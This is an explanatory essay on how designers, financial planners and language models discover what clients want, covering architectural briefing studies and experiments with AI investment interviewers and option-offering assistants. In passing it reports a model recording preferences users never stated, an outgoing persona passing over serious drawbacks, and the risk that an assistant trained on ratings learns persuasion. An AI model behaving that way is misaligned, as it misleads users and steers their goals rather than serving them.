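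Direct tests of briefing methods are hard to find. Smith, Kenley and Wyatt (1998), in *Evaluating the client briefing problem*, tried three techniques in a university design studio and surveyed the student architects' opinions of them. They concluded that no single technique was likely to be best in every situation, but that the team should clearly identify the client's strategic objectives before it starts work. They also met resistance to analytical techniques in the studio's culture. Students' opinions can show which techniques designers might accept, but not which would uncover more of what a client wants. Smith and colleagues call for more testing.

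### Drawing in order to ask

Other architects don't expect the brief to be finished before design begins. Heintz and Overgaard describe this as long-standing practice in Britain. One British architect called designing "a way of discovering what the brief is about." The client arrives with a short description of the kind and size of building, sometimes before choosing a site. The architect then draws several alternatives that differ in size or in how they use the site, and the brief gradually takes shape as the client chooses among them.

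*The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), by the philosopher Donald Schön, gives the best-known account of how this works. It describes designing as a conversation with the situation. The designer makes a move, such as drawing a wall, looks at everything it has changed, including effects she did not intend, and makes another move in response. In Schön's main example, a student named Petra is designing a school. Her six classrooms seem too small to do much with, so she tries larger L-shaped groups and finds that these bring neighboring grades together, which suits her ideas about teaching better. She may have recognized a goal she already had, as people do when they read a master list, or she may have found a good reason to like what she had just drawn.

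Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, observed something similar under controlled conditions. They gave nine industrial designers, each with at least five years of experience, two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train. The designers worked alone and thought aloud on camera. They could ask an experimenter for information, such as what passengers or cleaners had said, and the experimenter handed them a sheet on that topic. Five design teachers later scored the results without being told to favor any one quality.

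Each designer interpreted the assignment differently. After 26 minutes, one thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor of the train. He then learned that the toilets already emptied onto the tracks, was shocked, and decided to change that too. He began to design a container that would suck in and compress all the litter, and asked to check with the railway whether this was still part of the job. The judges gave his design the highest score for creativity and the second highest overall.

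His goal changed because he had started on a solution. Dorst and Cross call this pattern co-evolution, a term from earlier work on computational design. AI researchers have since trained a language model on the same idea. A designer notices some structure in the problem and uses it to sketch part of a solution. Developing that part shows her something new about the problem, so she revises the problem and continues until it fits the solution. In the train task, the designers read on separate sheets that newspapers made up 40% of the litter, that cleaners complained about collecting them, and that the railway wanted to recycle. They put these facts together and decided to collect newspapers separately. They then had to work out what to do with newspapers as well as how to improve a bin.

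This is evidence that a problem can change while someone is solving it. It is weaker evidence about clients, because none took part. The designers revised their own understanding of what the railway wanted without any feedback from the railway.

The same sessions allow a rough comparison between starting from the problem and starting from solutions. Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, sorted the nine designers by how they had spent their effort. Three concentrated on defining the problem, and their designs averaged 5.2 out of 10 for overall quality and 5.1 for creativity. Three others concentrated on generating solutions, and their designs averaged 4.6 for quality and 5.9 for creativity. The other three relied mostly on gathering information or on what they already knew.

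Scores for overall quality ran from 3.8 to 7.0 among the designers who started from the problem, and from 3.4 to 6.6 among those who started from solutions. Peña would have predicted this difference, but with three people in each group it could easily be chance. The designers who started from solutions identified more requirements along the way, an average of 41 compared with 36 for the others. Kruger and Cross had expected them to identify few, and suggest that people discover requirements while they work on solutions. The designer who identified the most, 46, had put the most effort into gathering information, so drawing is not the only way to find requirements.

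### A bench in a crematorium

To see whether a drawing can do this for a client, we need a recording that includes one. Smulders, Reymen and Dorst (2009), in *Modelling Co-Evolution in Design Practice*, analyzed two filmed meetings about an early design for a crematorium. They call the architect Adam and the client Anna.

Adam and Anna wondered whether a room could hold two coffins side by side for a double funeral. Neither knew how wide the trolleys were. Anna said they would get a measurement, but Adam was already sketching, and explained that he could enlarge the room or widen the opening. The sketch led them to talk about what people would see from inside, and then about windows with a view of the pond. Adam summed up by saying he thought Anna liked the calm, meditative feel of this.

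Anna agreed, then mentioned a use unrelated to double funerals. She said that "people sometimes like coming back in the chapel" when there are no services, and that it would be nice if they had somewhere to sit quietly. Adam suggested a built-in bench for a couple of people.

Nobody had asked Anna in this exchange who visits on days without funerals. She seems to have known about these visitors already, so the conversation probably did not create her wish from nothing. More likely, she had not thought of the visits as something an architect would design for until they discussed the view and the mood of the room.

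The sketch's contribution is harder to judge, because Adam's spoken summary came immediately before Anna's remark and the recording can't show whether the sketch or the summary prompted it. Someone might have learned the same thing without a sketch by asking, "Who comes here when there is no funeral?" A program could ask that too, but a person or a program would first have to think of the question, and here the subject came up only because of a problem with coffins.

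Smulders and colleagues found 13 stretches of conversation in which Adam or Anna added a new insight about the problem or the design. These made up 64% of the transcript of the first meeting and 24% of the second, which was held some months later and focused more on details. Anna opened six of the 13. One of them ended with Adam concluding that the audio-visual room needed a new brief, which under Peña's method he should have had before he drew the room. But this evidence comes from one building, and the definition of an insight is broad enough to include much ordinary problem-solving. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that such episodes also occurred regularly in a design team, and that the team leader often initiated them.

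Another of Adam's suggestions is less reassuring. The waiting room met the specifications, but he said it looked "kind of small to my eye." Smulders and colleagues note that he did not seem to have a problem that a larger room would solve, and that he and Anna then looked for such a problem. They decided that a couple of extra meters would give separate groups somewhere to sit when one funeral followed another. This may well be a real need that Adam's training helped him notice. It may also be a justification for something the architect wanted, and because Anna helped to think of that justification, she would probably remember it as her own.

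Architects bring their own wishes to a project. One of the Dutch architects told Heintz and Overgaard that his firm almost always looks for something in a project that isn't in the brief, which he called "the hidden agenda of the designer." Clients may benefit from this, since few would hire an architect to give them only what they could already describe. But it resembles how the Canadian financial advisors imposed their own style on clients' portfolios. The architect's influence is at least easier to see than the advisor's, provided the client can read the drawings.

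Many clients can't picture a room from a drawing, and Smulders and colleagues warn that the design process can run out of control when they fail to. A cardboard model makes it easier, as does tape on the floor of an empty hall, where the client could push a trolley between the lines. Even a good model is a limited substitute for being in the building. McDonnell and Lloyd (2014), in *Beyond specification*, followed the design of a complex building over seven years. They found that the architect and client described the experience of being in it differently, and that their descriptions changed once it was built and occupied.

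### When the first drawing sticks

A drawing can also end the search too soon. Design fixation means holding on to an early idea when a better one is available, and it can affect the client as well as the designer. If Leonard's architect shows him a drawing of a clinic around a courtyard at their second meeting, Leonard may spend the next year improving the courtyard without ever asking whether the patients wanted one. Drawings also include details that nobody has decided on, because the architect has to put the door somewhere, and a polished picture makes that guess look like a recommendation.

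The nine designers in the train experiment illustrate how an early idea can take hold. All of them thought of collecting newspapers separately and believed the idea was original, and many expected it to beat the competition. In an earlier study with the same assignment, all 21 students had thought of it too. Dorst and Cross say that none of the designers could resist it. The idea was sensible, but a client who saw only one of these designs could not have known that it was the obvious answer.

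Neither the train experiment nor the interviews with architects can show how often clients fixate on a first drawing. A drawing could narrow a client's thinking, as sample goals did for the MBA students. If people construct some of their preferences as they go, it may even create a wish instead of revealing one. But the architects told Heintz and Overgaard that concrete proposals always make clients rethink what they expect, partly by showing them possibilities they had not known about. Both could happen to the same client, who might discard her old idea on seeing the drawing and then become too attached to the new one.

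Peña's followers argue for asking about goals first because discovering them late is expensive. Suppose that patients in addiction treatment skip appointments at Leonard's clinic because their neighbors can see them in the waiting room. If a counselor mentions this during programming, the programmer writes it on a card. If it comes up when the drawings are nearly complete, the architect and engineers must move a corridor and everything attached to it. Once the clinic is open, the choice is between demolition and losing those patients. WBDG illustrates this with an unnumbered graph of falling influence and rising cost. In a doctoral thesis on clients in building projects, Kurokawa likewise found that clients became less able to choose the options they preferred as a project went on.

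But this is a reason to find out early what the client wants, not to put off drawing. A rough sketch made in the second week costs very little to throw away. The expense comes from drawings that other people have started to use in their own work, and from briefs that nobody can change. In the Netherlands, the brief is part of the contract, and the architect's fee can depend on meeting it. A Dutch architect complained to Heintz and Overgaard that project managers would compare the first sketch with the whole brief. Clients have a good reason to want such a contract, because without it they may have trouble showing that the architect ignored what they asked for. But the contract also makes it awkward when someone like Anna remembers the quiet visitors in the middle of a meeting.

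Neither asking first nor drawing first has made clients reliably happy. Mertens, Hamarat and Elsen cite a survey of 1,330 people who had built their own homes between 2000 and 2013. Only half were satisfied with their architects at the end, and almost half reported stress. Delays and bills could explain much of that, and the figures don't show which architects had asked first and which had drawn first. *From Barriers to Bridges* (Mertens, 2025), a thesis on home design in Belgium, recommends that architect and client learn from each other early, use tools that help them understand each other, and treat the architect as more a mediator than an author.

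Leonard's architect could settle some matters in writing before she draws, such as the budget, the number of exam rooms and which people must not meet. Then she could bring two or three rough plans that differ in something he has found hard to put into words, such as how the clinic should feel to a frightened patient entering it. Comparing several plans would give him a reason to say why he prefers one, whereas he might simply approve or correct a single plan. Before showing them to him, she could ask what he hopes to see, for the same reason that a planner's clients should write down their own goals before they read the master list.

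## A language model that interviews investors

Unlike a printed list, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies) can ask a client what she means by an answer. It could hold something like a planner's discovery interview at almost no cost. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such an interview finds out what an investor wants, and what happens to the advice when it fails.

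The researchers recruited 64 people at a university who were interested in investing and kept the data from 60. Each participant played an investor described in a story of 150 to 200 words. One investor wanted fast-growing healthcare companies and took measured risks. Another wanted steady returns from established companies that paid regular dividends. The third took risks on companies whose shares looked cheap, put up with sharp falls in price, and favored industries that rise and fall with the economy. Each story contained three preferences but did not list them, so participants had to work them out as they answered.

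The interviewer was Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with a list of topics to cover, such as industry and acceptable risk. After each answer, it checked the list and asked another question if any topics remained. The median interview took about five minutes. The model then wrote up its notes, and the researchers counted how many of the story's preferences appeared in them. A human financial expert, given the same instructions, held nine interviews, three for each story.

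| Investor in the story | Preferences captured by the expert | Preferences captured by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in healthcare | 78% | 78% |
| Steady income | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the model learned almost nothing about the risk-taker. The expert's figures are rough because they rest on only 27 preferences, three from each of nine interviews, of which the expert captured 23. Even if the expert had missed two more of the risk-taker's preferences, the score would have been 67%, still well above the model's.

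### Confused terms and invented preferences

Takayanagi and colleagues reviewed the failed interviews and found two main causes. One was that participants confused financial terms. A growth stock is a share in a company that investors expect to grow quickly, while a value stock looks cheap compared with what the company earns or owns. A cyclical company, such as a carmaker, does well in a boom and badly in a recession, while a supermarket sells about the same amount in both. The risk-taker wanted value stocks in cyclical industries, so that story depended on the distinctions that participants got wrong.

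The other cause was that the model sometimes recorded preferences the participant had not stated, or had even contradicted. This was more likely when participants were unsure or gave conflicting answers. For example, an investor might express interest in "consumer discretionary" companies, which sell things people can put off buying, such as cars and vacations, and then ask for noncyclical stocks. These answers conflict because people put off such purchases in a recession. A planner who noticed the conflict could explain the terms and ask which answer the client had meant, but the model tended to write down a preference anyway.

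Participants had no chance to correct the notes. When genetic counselors agree on goals with a client, they propose an agenda and check that the client accepts it. A similar check would have let participants reject a preference they had never expressed. It would have helped less with confused terms, because someone who thinks "value" means "growth" would approve the wrong preference. To catch that error, the model would need to ask about the investments themselves, perhaps by describing two companies and asking which one the person would rather own.

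### What followed from a bad interview

Participants then discussed four companies with the model, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. In some conversations the model had its notes from the interview, and in others it did not. An expert had already scored each company from 0 to 3 by how many of the story's preferences it met. The researchers compared each participant's ranking with the expert's using a rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. With four companies and no ties, the formula is:

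correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10

A participant who swapped the expert's first and second choices would score 1 − (1 + 1) / 10 = 0.8.

| Advisor | All participants | After a successful interview | After a failed interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 0.11 | – | – |
| With notes | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| With notes, outgoing persona | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| With notes, conscientious persona | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

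Takayanagi and colleagues counted an interview as successful if the notes captured more than half of the investor's preferences. After a failed interview, participants slightly favored the companies that suited their investor least, and they did worse than those whose advisor had no notes. The researchers conclude that a model with the wrong notes actively directs people to the wrong stocks.

That is plausible, since the model would praise a company for matching preferences the investor didn't have. But the interviews did not fail at random. A participant who confused growth with value in the interview probably still confused them when ranking the companies, and might have ranked them badly with any advisor. The averages also imply that only about seven interviews failed in the group behind the −0.23. To separate the model's influence from the participant's confusion, researchers could give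 the model wrong notes for a random half of participants.

### What the clients noticed

Participants rated each advisor on seven statements, from 1 to 7. For "The advisor understands my needs," the average was 5.7 when the model had its notes and 5.8 when it did not. The only clear difference was that participants rated the model higher with notes for providing the financial knowledge they needed (6.0 against 5.5). The model had interviewed them in both cases, so the interview may have been enough to make them feel understood, even when the advice did not use their answers.

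About half of the participants instead compared two personas that the researchers had given the model, one outgoing and agreeable and the other conscientious, reserved and rather anxious. Participants were more willing to use the outgoing advisor (5.5 against 4.9), but their rankings after talking to it were further from the expert's. Takayanagi and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference in rankings, so it is less certain than the difference in ratings. It may have arisen because, in the conversations they analysed, the outgoing advisor used more positive words and passed over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one gave a more balanced account.

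A friendly manner made little difference to how much the advisor learned in the interview. The notes captured 70% of preferences with the outgoing persona, 73% with the conscientious one and 69% with neither. The outgoing persona did make people more willing to rely on the advisor. However, the participants were playing a part and had nothing embarrassing to reveal, so the experiment can't show whether warmth would help a client disclose a painful goal.

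Clients of human advisors have the same difficulty, because someone who can't judge a portfolio also can't tell when it reflects the advisor's preferences instead of their own. A model's mistakes may be easier to find, because a firm can save every conversation and have an expert compare it with the notes.

### Stronger models and simulated clients

The sessions took place in October and November 2024, with a model that was small even by the standards of the time. Most tests of newer models use a simulated client instead of a human. *Conv-FinRe* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 picked up a user's hidden attitude to risk in the first ten steps of an interaction, and that most models stopped improving after that.

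Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, built an interviewer that does what Takayanagi and colleagues had recommended and looks for contradictions. The program keeps 200 guesses about how much the client cares about such things as risk, fees and income. Each answer gives more weight to the guesses that fit it. The program then compares possible next questions by how much each would reduce its uncertainty about which portfolios suit the client best:

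expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

The program chooses the next question mainly by this score, and Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model than Llama, writes the question. Suppose Tania and Bonnie say they won't accept any portfolio above a certain level of risk, but their other answers favor a portfolio above that level. The program can ask whether the limit is firm or only a tendency, and exactly what the limit is.

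Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played five investors, each with hidden numbers for how much they cared about each feature. After every answer, the program picked one of 75 portfolios, and the researchers measured how far that portfolio fell short of the best one for that investor. The average shortfall was 0.28 after one question and 0.04 after five. Two earlier methods still had shortfalls of 0.56 and 0.46 after five questions.

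Further questions then made the results worse, doubling the shortfall to 0.08 by the fifteenth. A simpler version that only asked clients to choose between two portfolios had reached 0.03 by then. Tiwari and colleagues think that late questions of other kinds worsened an estimate that was already good, and the program would normally stop before that point. Their comparisons don't show whether the search for contradictions helped, because they don't isolate it.

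The simulated clients also had consistent preferences and were unlikely to confuse a growth stock with a value stock, so they did not pose the problem that Llama failed to handle. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people for future work.

Both studies also fixed what the client wanted before the interview began. Takayanagi's participants were not experts, but the story gave them definite preferences. The preferences were for kinds of stock, which are a means to other goals. If Denise had taken part as herself, the model might have correctly recorded that she wanted low risk and regular dividends, and received a perfect score even if her fear of becoming a burden to her sons never came up.

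### What people ask a chatbot about money

Most people who go to a chatbot for financial advice start by asking it a question. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a language model: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. The researchers kept the messages from 952 people, about half of whom had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

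The descriptions averaged 43 words, and the two requests averaged 27 words each. Only about a third of the descriptions included a dollar amount. According to Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, a person might ask in a typical message where to invest $50 now and another $25 every month. That message leaves out what the money is for and when the person will need it.

Some people did state a goal. A 25-year-old with about $80,000 saved wanted to go out more and enjoy life without sacrificing those savings, but struggled "to justify spending." Given a version of this case with savings of about $24,000, the model suggested putting a fixed sum each month into a separate account for fun. That addresses the goal, but a planner would probably also have asked what the savings were for, since the answer might show how much this person could afford to spend.

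To estimate what such advice would do over a lifetime, the researchers simulated 1,000 people from age 22. For each year of a person's life, they drew a message written by someone of similar age, income and employment, put in the simulated person's figures, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then applied that year's pay changes, job losses and market returns.

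The advice was mostly good by the standards of economic theory. Nearly all the simulated people who followed it had more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas over a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less. The model's replies also covered subjects that people had left out. For example, 84% of the replies mentioned keeping money readily available, usually as an emergency fund, though only 6% of people had brought this up. But simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending by about half, even when they had savings. The main patterns were similar with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

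The results also depended on who wrote the messages. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with messages from one group at a time, keeping the pay changes, job losses and market returns the same.

| Messages written by | Average wealth at age 60, compared with the other group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who missed at least one of five questions testing financial knowledge | $46,000 less (4.1%) | Smaller share in stocks |
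| People who had not used AI for financial advice | $100,000 less (5.7%) | Less saving |
| Women | $60,000 less (4.1%) | Smaller share in stocks |

To find out why advice to men and women differed, the researchers took the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The model recommended putting 1.50 percentage points less in diversified stock funds when a message was written by a woman and labeled as a woman's than when it was written by a man and labeled as a man's. The wording accounted for 0.96 points of this gap, or about two-thirds, and the label for the other 0.54. These figures are for the advice given in a single year, so they don't show how much of the $60,000 came from wording and how much from the label, although some accounts of the study use them that way.

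Stocks earn more on average but can fall sharply, and some people would rather have less money and fewer shocks. Women were more likely to mention debt and safe places to keep savings, and the model may have been right to respond to that. Calling the whole $60,000 a cost assumes that the women wanted the same things from their money as the men.

The estimates also assume that people follow the advice every year. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. But a donation is easier to judge than an unfamiliar stock, and people may rely more on advice when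 they have no opinion of their own.

### Would it help to ask first?

If two-thirds of the difference in stock advice comes from how people write, a model that questioned everyone before advising them might seem able to remove it. Choukhmane and colleagues could not test this directly because, as they acknowledge in an earlier version of their study, they collected single messages rather than conversations. They did test two other ways of giving the model more information.

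The researchers first added the simulated person's age, income, savings and other financial facts to every message. The advice barely changed, and people who lost their jobs still cut their spending by about as much. So a chatbot that asked only for the facts on a bank's application form would probably not help much. But the check pooled everyone's messages, and the facts may have mattered more for people who wrote very little. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that people with low financial literacy gave the model less information and got less personalized advice.

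Second, they replaced the messages with a long "academic" prompt containing the same kind of facts, assumptions about taxes and investment returns, and instructions to act in the client's best interest and plan for a whole lifetime. After a job loss, people following this advice cut their spending less and recovered sooner. In retirement, the share of withdrawals at or below 4% of savings, a common rule of thumb, dropped from 98% to 9%. Even with this prompt, the model did not rebalance portfolios, which means moving money between stocks and safer investments after prices change.

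The academic prompt also supplied a goal by telling the model that the client was single, had no dependents and did not care about wealth after death. Such a client can spend more in retirement, so some of the improvement may have come from answering a question that most people's messages had left open. But the researchers made up that answer and used it for everyone. It would be wrong for a client who hopes to leave her children a house, and a model could learn of that hope only by asking her.

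Interviewing a client helps only if the model uses the answers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models based their investment advice mainly on how much risk clients said they would tolerate, and largely disregarded the rest of their situation, including whether they could afford a loss. Risk questionnaires have the same weakness. A model could ask Denise 20 good questions, be told about her mother's nursing home, and still choose her portfolio based only on her answer about risk.

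Asking questions would not remove the effect of the gender label either, because most people reveal their gender when they talk about their lives. If men and women do want different things on average, a good interview might widen the gap between the shares in stocks recommended to them. It would be better to judge the advice by how well it fits each person's goals. One problem by that standard is that the model gives different advice in response to the same question. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same message five times, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, several times the average difference between men and women.

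The people who would gain most from an interview may also find its questions hardest to answer. Someone who doesn't know what to ask a chatbot about investing is unlikely to know whether she prefers value stocks, but she can probably say who depends on her income and what she would do if her savings fell by a fifth. To test whether questions like these help, researchers could ask participants to write to the model and have it question a random half of them before replying. A few weeks later, all the participants would rank their goals using a master list. Planners who didn't know which participants the model had questioned would then judge how well the advice each person received served those goals.

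## A language model that shows options to undecided users

When a request is unclear, an AI assistant can ask a clarifying question, such as whether someone who wants a pasta recipe eats meat. Language models have often picked one interpretation and answered instead. Zhang, Knox and Choi, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this comes from how developers collect ratings for training. Raters see only the conversation so far, so they judge a question before it has helped anyone.

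### Training models to ask

Early experiments told a model to ask users about their preferences. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences on one topic, such as when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Some answered questions from GPT-4, while others wrote a paragraph or labeled examples. GPT-4 then used each person's responses to predict their judgments about new cases. It often predicted better from answers to its questions than from the paragraphs, and people said the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated.

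In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to ask better questions by letting it practice on another model, which played users with invented life stories. For each request, GPT-4 read the user's life story and wrote an ideal answer. The small model held ten short conversations about the request, and the researchers kept the one that made the ideal answer most likely. They then trained the small model on the conversations they kept. After two rounds, its answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

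In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) rewarded a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. After each possible reply, a simulated user continued the conversation for a turn or more. The reward depended on how well the task turned out, how little the user had to read and write, and how engaging the conversation was. A question could therefore earn a higher reward than an immediate draft if it led to a better document later.

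In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions and 28% of clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. When 201 people wrote documents with an AI's help, the model's training raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

### When the user has no answer

The simulated users in these two training methods already knew what they wanted. Andukuri's had complete life stories, and Wu's were working toward an article that already existed. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who doesn't know. The user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, reads a rather formal draft, and feels that it is wrong but can't say why. They suggest "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what kind, but they aren't sure. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after is too distant. After reading both, they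 realize they want an essay that is personal but restrained.

Kim and colleagues distinguish between asking users for a goal they already have and intent discovery, in which an assistant helps users form a goal by showing them possibilities. They draw on work by Schön and by Dorst and Cross, who described how designers came to understand a problem by trying out solutions.

A question can also show the user a possibility. A user asked "What kind of animal?" has to come up with an answer, but one asked "Would you like it to be about a cat?" only has to recognize whether the suggestion is right. One of Wu's participants praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of." *Asking What Matters*, a study of software engineering tasks, concludes that a good clarifying question must ask for something the user can realistically provide.

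### A simulated user who discovers goals

To reward a model for helping users discover goals, Kim and colleagues had to know what each user had discovered so far, which nobody can observe in a real person. So they built simulated users. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a finished story, article or drawing, listed its specific features, and rewrote them in vaguer and vaguer terms. It arranged these requirements, which the researchers call intents, into trees with the vaguest at the top. A piece of work had about 27 intents on average. For a poem about a cat, one tree might look like this:

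- Includes an animal
  - Includes a pet
    - The pet is a cat
    - The pet is indoors

The user begins with only a few of the vague intents and can't ask for the others. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the user and judges each reply. If a draft satisfies a hidden intent, or a question raises it directly, the user discovers it and can ask for it from then on. The user can't discover "cat" before discovering "pet."

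A near miss also helps. For example, a poem about a dog adds 0.25 to a running total for the intent "cat." When the total passes a threshold, which varies at random between intents, "cat" begins to emerge, and the user can hint at it but not yet name it. More near misses can complete the discovery.

The reward for each reply is the number of newly discovered intents minus a penalty for length:

reward = newly discovered intents − penalty

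penalty = 0.001 × (tokens beyond the first 250), but never more than 1

In one later stage of training, the penalty began at 500 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 250.

Suppose the user asks for a poem with an animal, and the model replies with three short openings, about an eagle, a fox, and a dog asleep by a fireplace. The dog satisfies "includes a pet," and the fireplace puts the pet indoors. The user knew one intent and now knows three. If the reply is 400 tokens long, the reward is:

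(3 − 1) − 0.001 × (400 − 250) = 2 − 0.15 = 1.85

If the model had asked "What kind of animal?", the user would have had no answer and the reward would have been 0. A single 400-token poem about an eagle would have scored −0.15, unless the eagle was the last near miss the user needed to discover "pet."

Kim and colleagues wanted discovery to come first, so they capped the penalty at 1. A reply that uncovers even one intent therefore can't score below zero, however long it is. But the cap also lets a model raise its score by offering many options, since one of them may fit. The penalty seems to have done little to prevent this, because conversations grew only about 2% longer when the researchers trained a version without it.

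For the training data, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 each wrote a reply at every turn. GPT-4.1 had instructions to explore possibilities with the user. The researchers scored both replies and continued the conversation with the better one. They then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1 8B, on the results. Takayanagi and colleagues had used Llama-3.1 8B to interview investors.

### What the training changed

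Kim and colleagues tested the models on 100 new pieces of work for each of three tasks. Each score below is the share of intents that a model uncovered in five turns, excluding intents that every model or no model uncovered. Each score is for the best version of the model, with or without the new training.

| Task | Llama without the training | Llama with it | Qwen without the training | Qwen with it |
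|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

The training helped in five of the six comparisons, usually by a few points. Llama's gains persisted when GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the user, so they did not depend on a single simulator.

Llama did not improve on technical writing. Kim and colleagues point out that articles share structural conventions, which have to be right before the user can discover anything more specific, and that the trained model kept varying them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen improved by seven points on the same task.

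The training also changed how Qwen behaved in creative writing. Before, Qwen gave the user a single draft or revision at every turn in 91% of three-turn stretches. After the first stage of training, it often offered options turn after turn. A language model acting as judge rated these conversations far more interactive (90 out of 100, up from 36), but they uncovered no more of what the user wanted (34.9, down from 35.2). With further training, Qwen learned to alternate between offering options and developing one, and its score for uncovering what the user wanted rose to 45.2. Kim and colleagues explain that developing one option can help the user arrive at more specific goals. An architect's client might need to see one plan worked out before she notices that the hallway is too dark.

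CollabLLM did worse than the untrained Llama on all three tasks. Kim and colleagues say it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. But they had built those users to be unable to answer open questions, so this result follows largely from their assumption and is weak evidence about real people. A fairer comparison used a copy of Wu's own setup, in which the simulated user has a finished article in mind and can answer. The new model did better than CollabLLM there too, producing documents more similar to the target article (0.274 against 0.214).

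### Seventy-five people

Kim and colleagues then recruited 75 people online to write a story, poem or personal essay with an AI. They randomly assigned each person to the original Qwen, Qwen with instructions to help users discover what they want, or the newly trained version. The sessions took about 15 minutes on average.

| Version of Qwen | Rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10 | Approximate number of people, if each group had 25 |
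|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20 |
| With instructions only | 72% | 18 |
| Newly trained | 84% | 21 |

The newly trained version led the original by one person and the version with instructions by three. Either lead could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues also report that people using the trained version were more satisfied with their finished writing and spent less time on it.

In their comments, people said that the original Qwen carried out commands reliably but repeated itself and made only minor changes. They said the version with instructions "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own" but wasted time before getting started. Those who used the trained version praised its suggestions, though some called its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised." One complained that it had removed an idea they had asked it to adjust.

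None of the 75 people used CollabLLM or any other model trained mainly to ask questions, so the study can't show whether undecided people do better when an assistant shows them options or when it asks good questions.

### Uncovering a wish or supplying one

In the simulation, the wish for a cat exists before the conversation begins, because the tree comes from a finished poem about a cat. The user will still want a cat however appealingly the model describes the dog. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. Real users may start with no direction and form their goals entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over those goals.

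A real person might see the dog, like it and ask for more. That does no harm in a poem. But suppose Tania and Bonnie, the couple saving for a beach condo, ask a chatbot what they might do in retirement. It describes a year of travel, a small farm and a house near their friends, and they choose the farm. They may have wanted something like it all along, or they may just have liked it best of the three. In that case, they could spend 20 years saving for a farm they would never have thought of if the chatbot had described a sailboat instead.

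We can't tell from users' later comments whether they already had a wish or got it from the model. One participant in the study said that the model "anticipated what I was thinking," but that person may have taken up the model's idea so readily that it felt like their own.

Kim and colleagues checked whether people changed their minds and found real reversals, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme, in only four of the 75 conversations. This low number fits either explanation, because people who adopt an assistant's suggestion have no more reason to reverse themselves than people who discover a wish they already had. The researchers may also have missed some reversals, because they reviewed only the likely cases that a language model had flagged.

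The model at least earns no reward for talking a simulated user out of wanting a cat. But no such tree is available for real users. A company that trained its assistant on conversations with real customers would have to reward something it could observe, such as whether customers accepted a suggestion or rated the conversation highly. A persuasive assistant could do well on both measures without learning what customers wanted.

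Experiments have given mixed results on how much an AI's suggestions change what people want. ChatGPT's advice did not change people's lottery splits, and chatting about a dilemma changed the values people reported only briefly. In *Just-In-Time Objectives*, however, almost nobody replaced the AI-generated objectives. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ.

How finished a suggestion looks may matter. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to move away from an AI's complete, polished work, much as a client can get attached to an architect's first drawing. They recommend that models explore in small steps before producing anything complete. They also found that a model's options lacked variety even when it was meant to offer different ones. If thousands of undecided people choose among similar options, many of them may end up wanting similar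 things.

As with a master list, a researcher could randomly vary which options users see, then ask them again a few weeks later what they want. If seeing an option makes people want it, those who saw the farm would want a farm more often than those who saw the sailboat.

### Goals the user leaves out

Sometimes a user has a definite goal but doesn't mention it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot immediately pays from the checking account, which leads to overdraft fees.

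Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can work out unstated goals, using 500 planning puzzles in which a robot carries out a task for a person. In one kind, the robot stacks blocks. The person might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and the robot holding block 2, but mention only the first. The model also sees the steps that the person expects the robot to take. These contain clues to the other goals, but some clues are misleading because the person is wrong about the starting position. An answer counts as fully correct only if it names every goal and no others.

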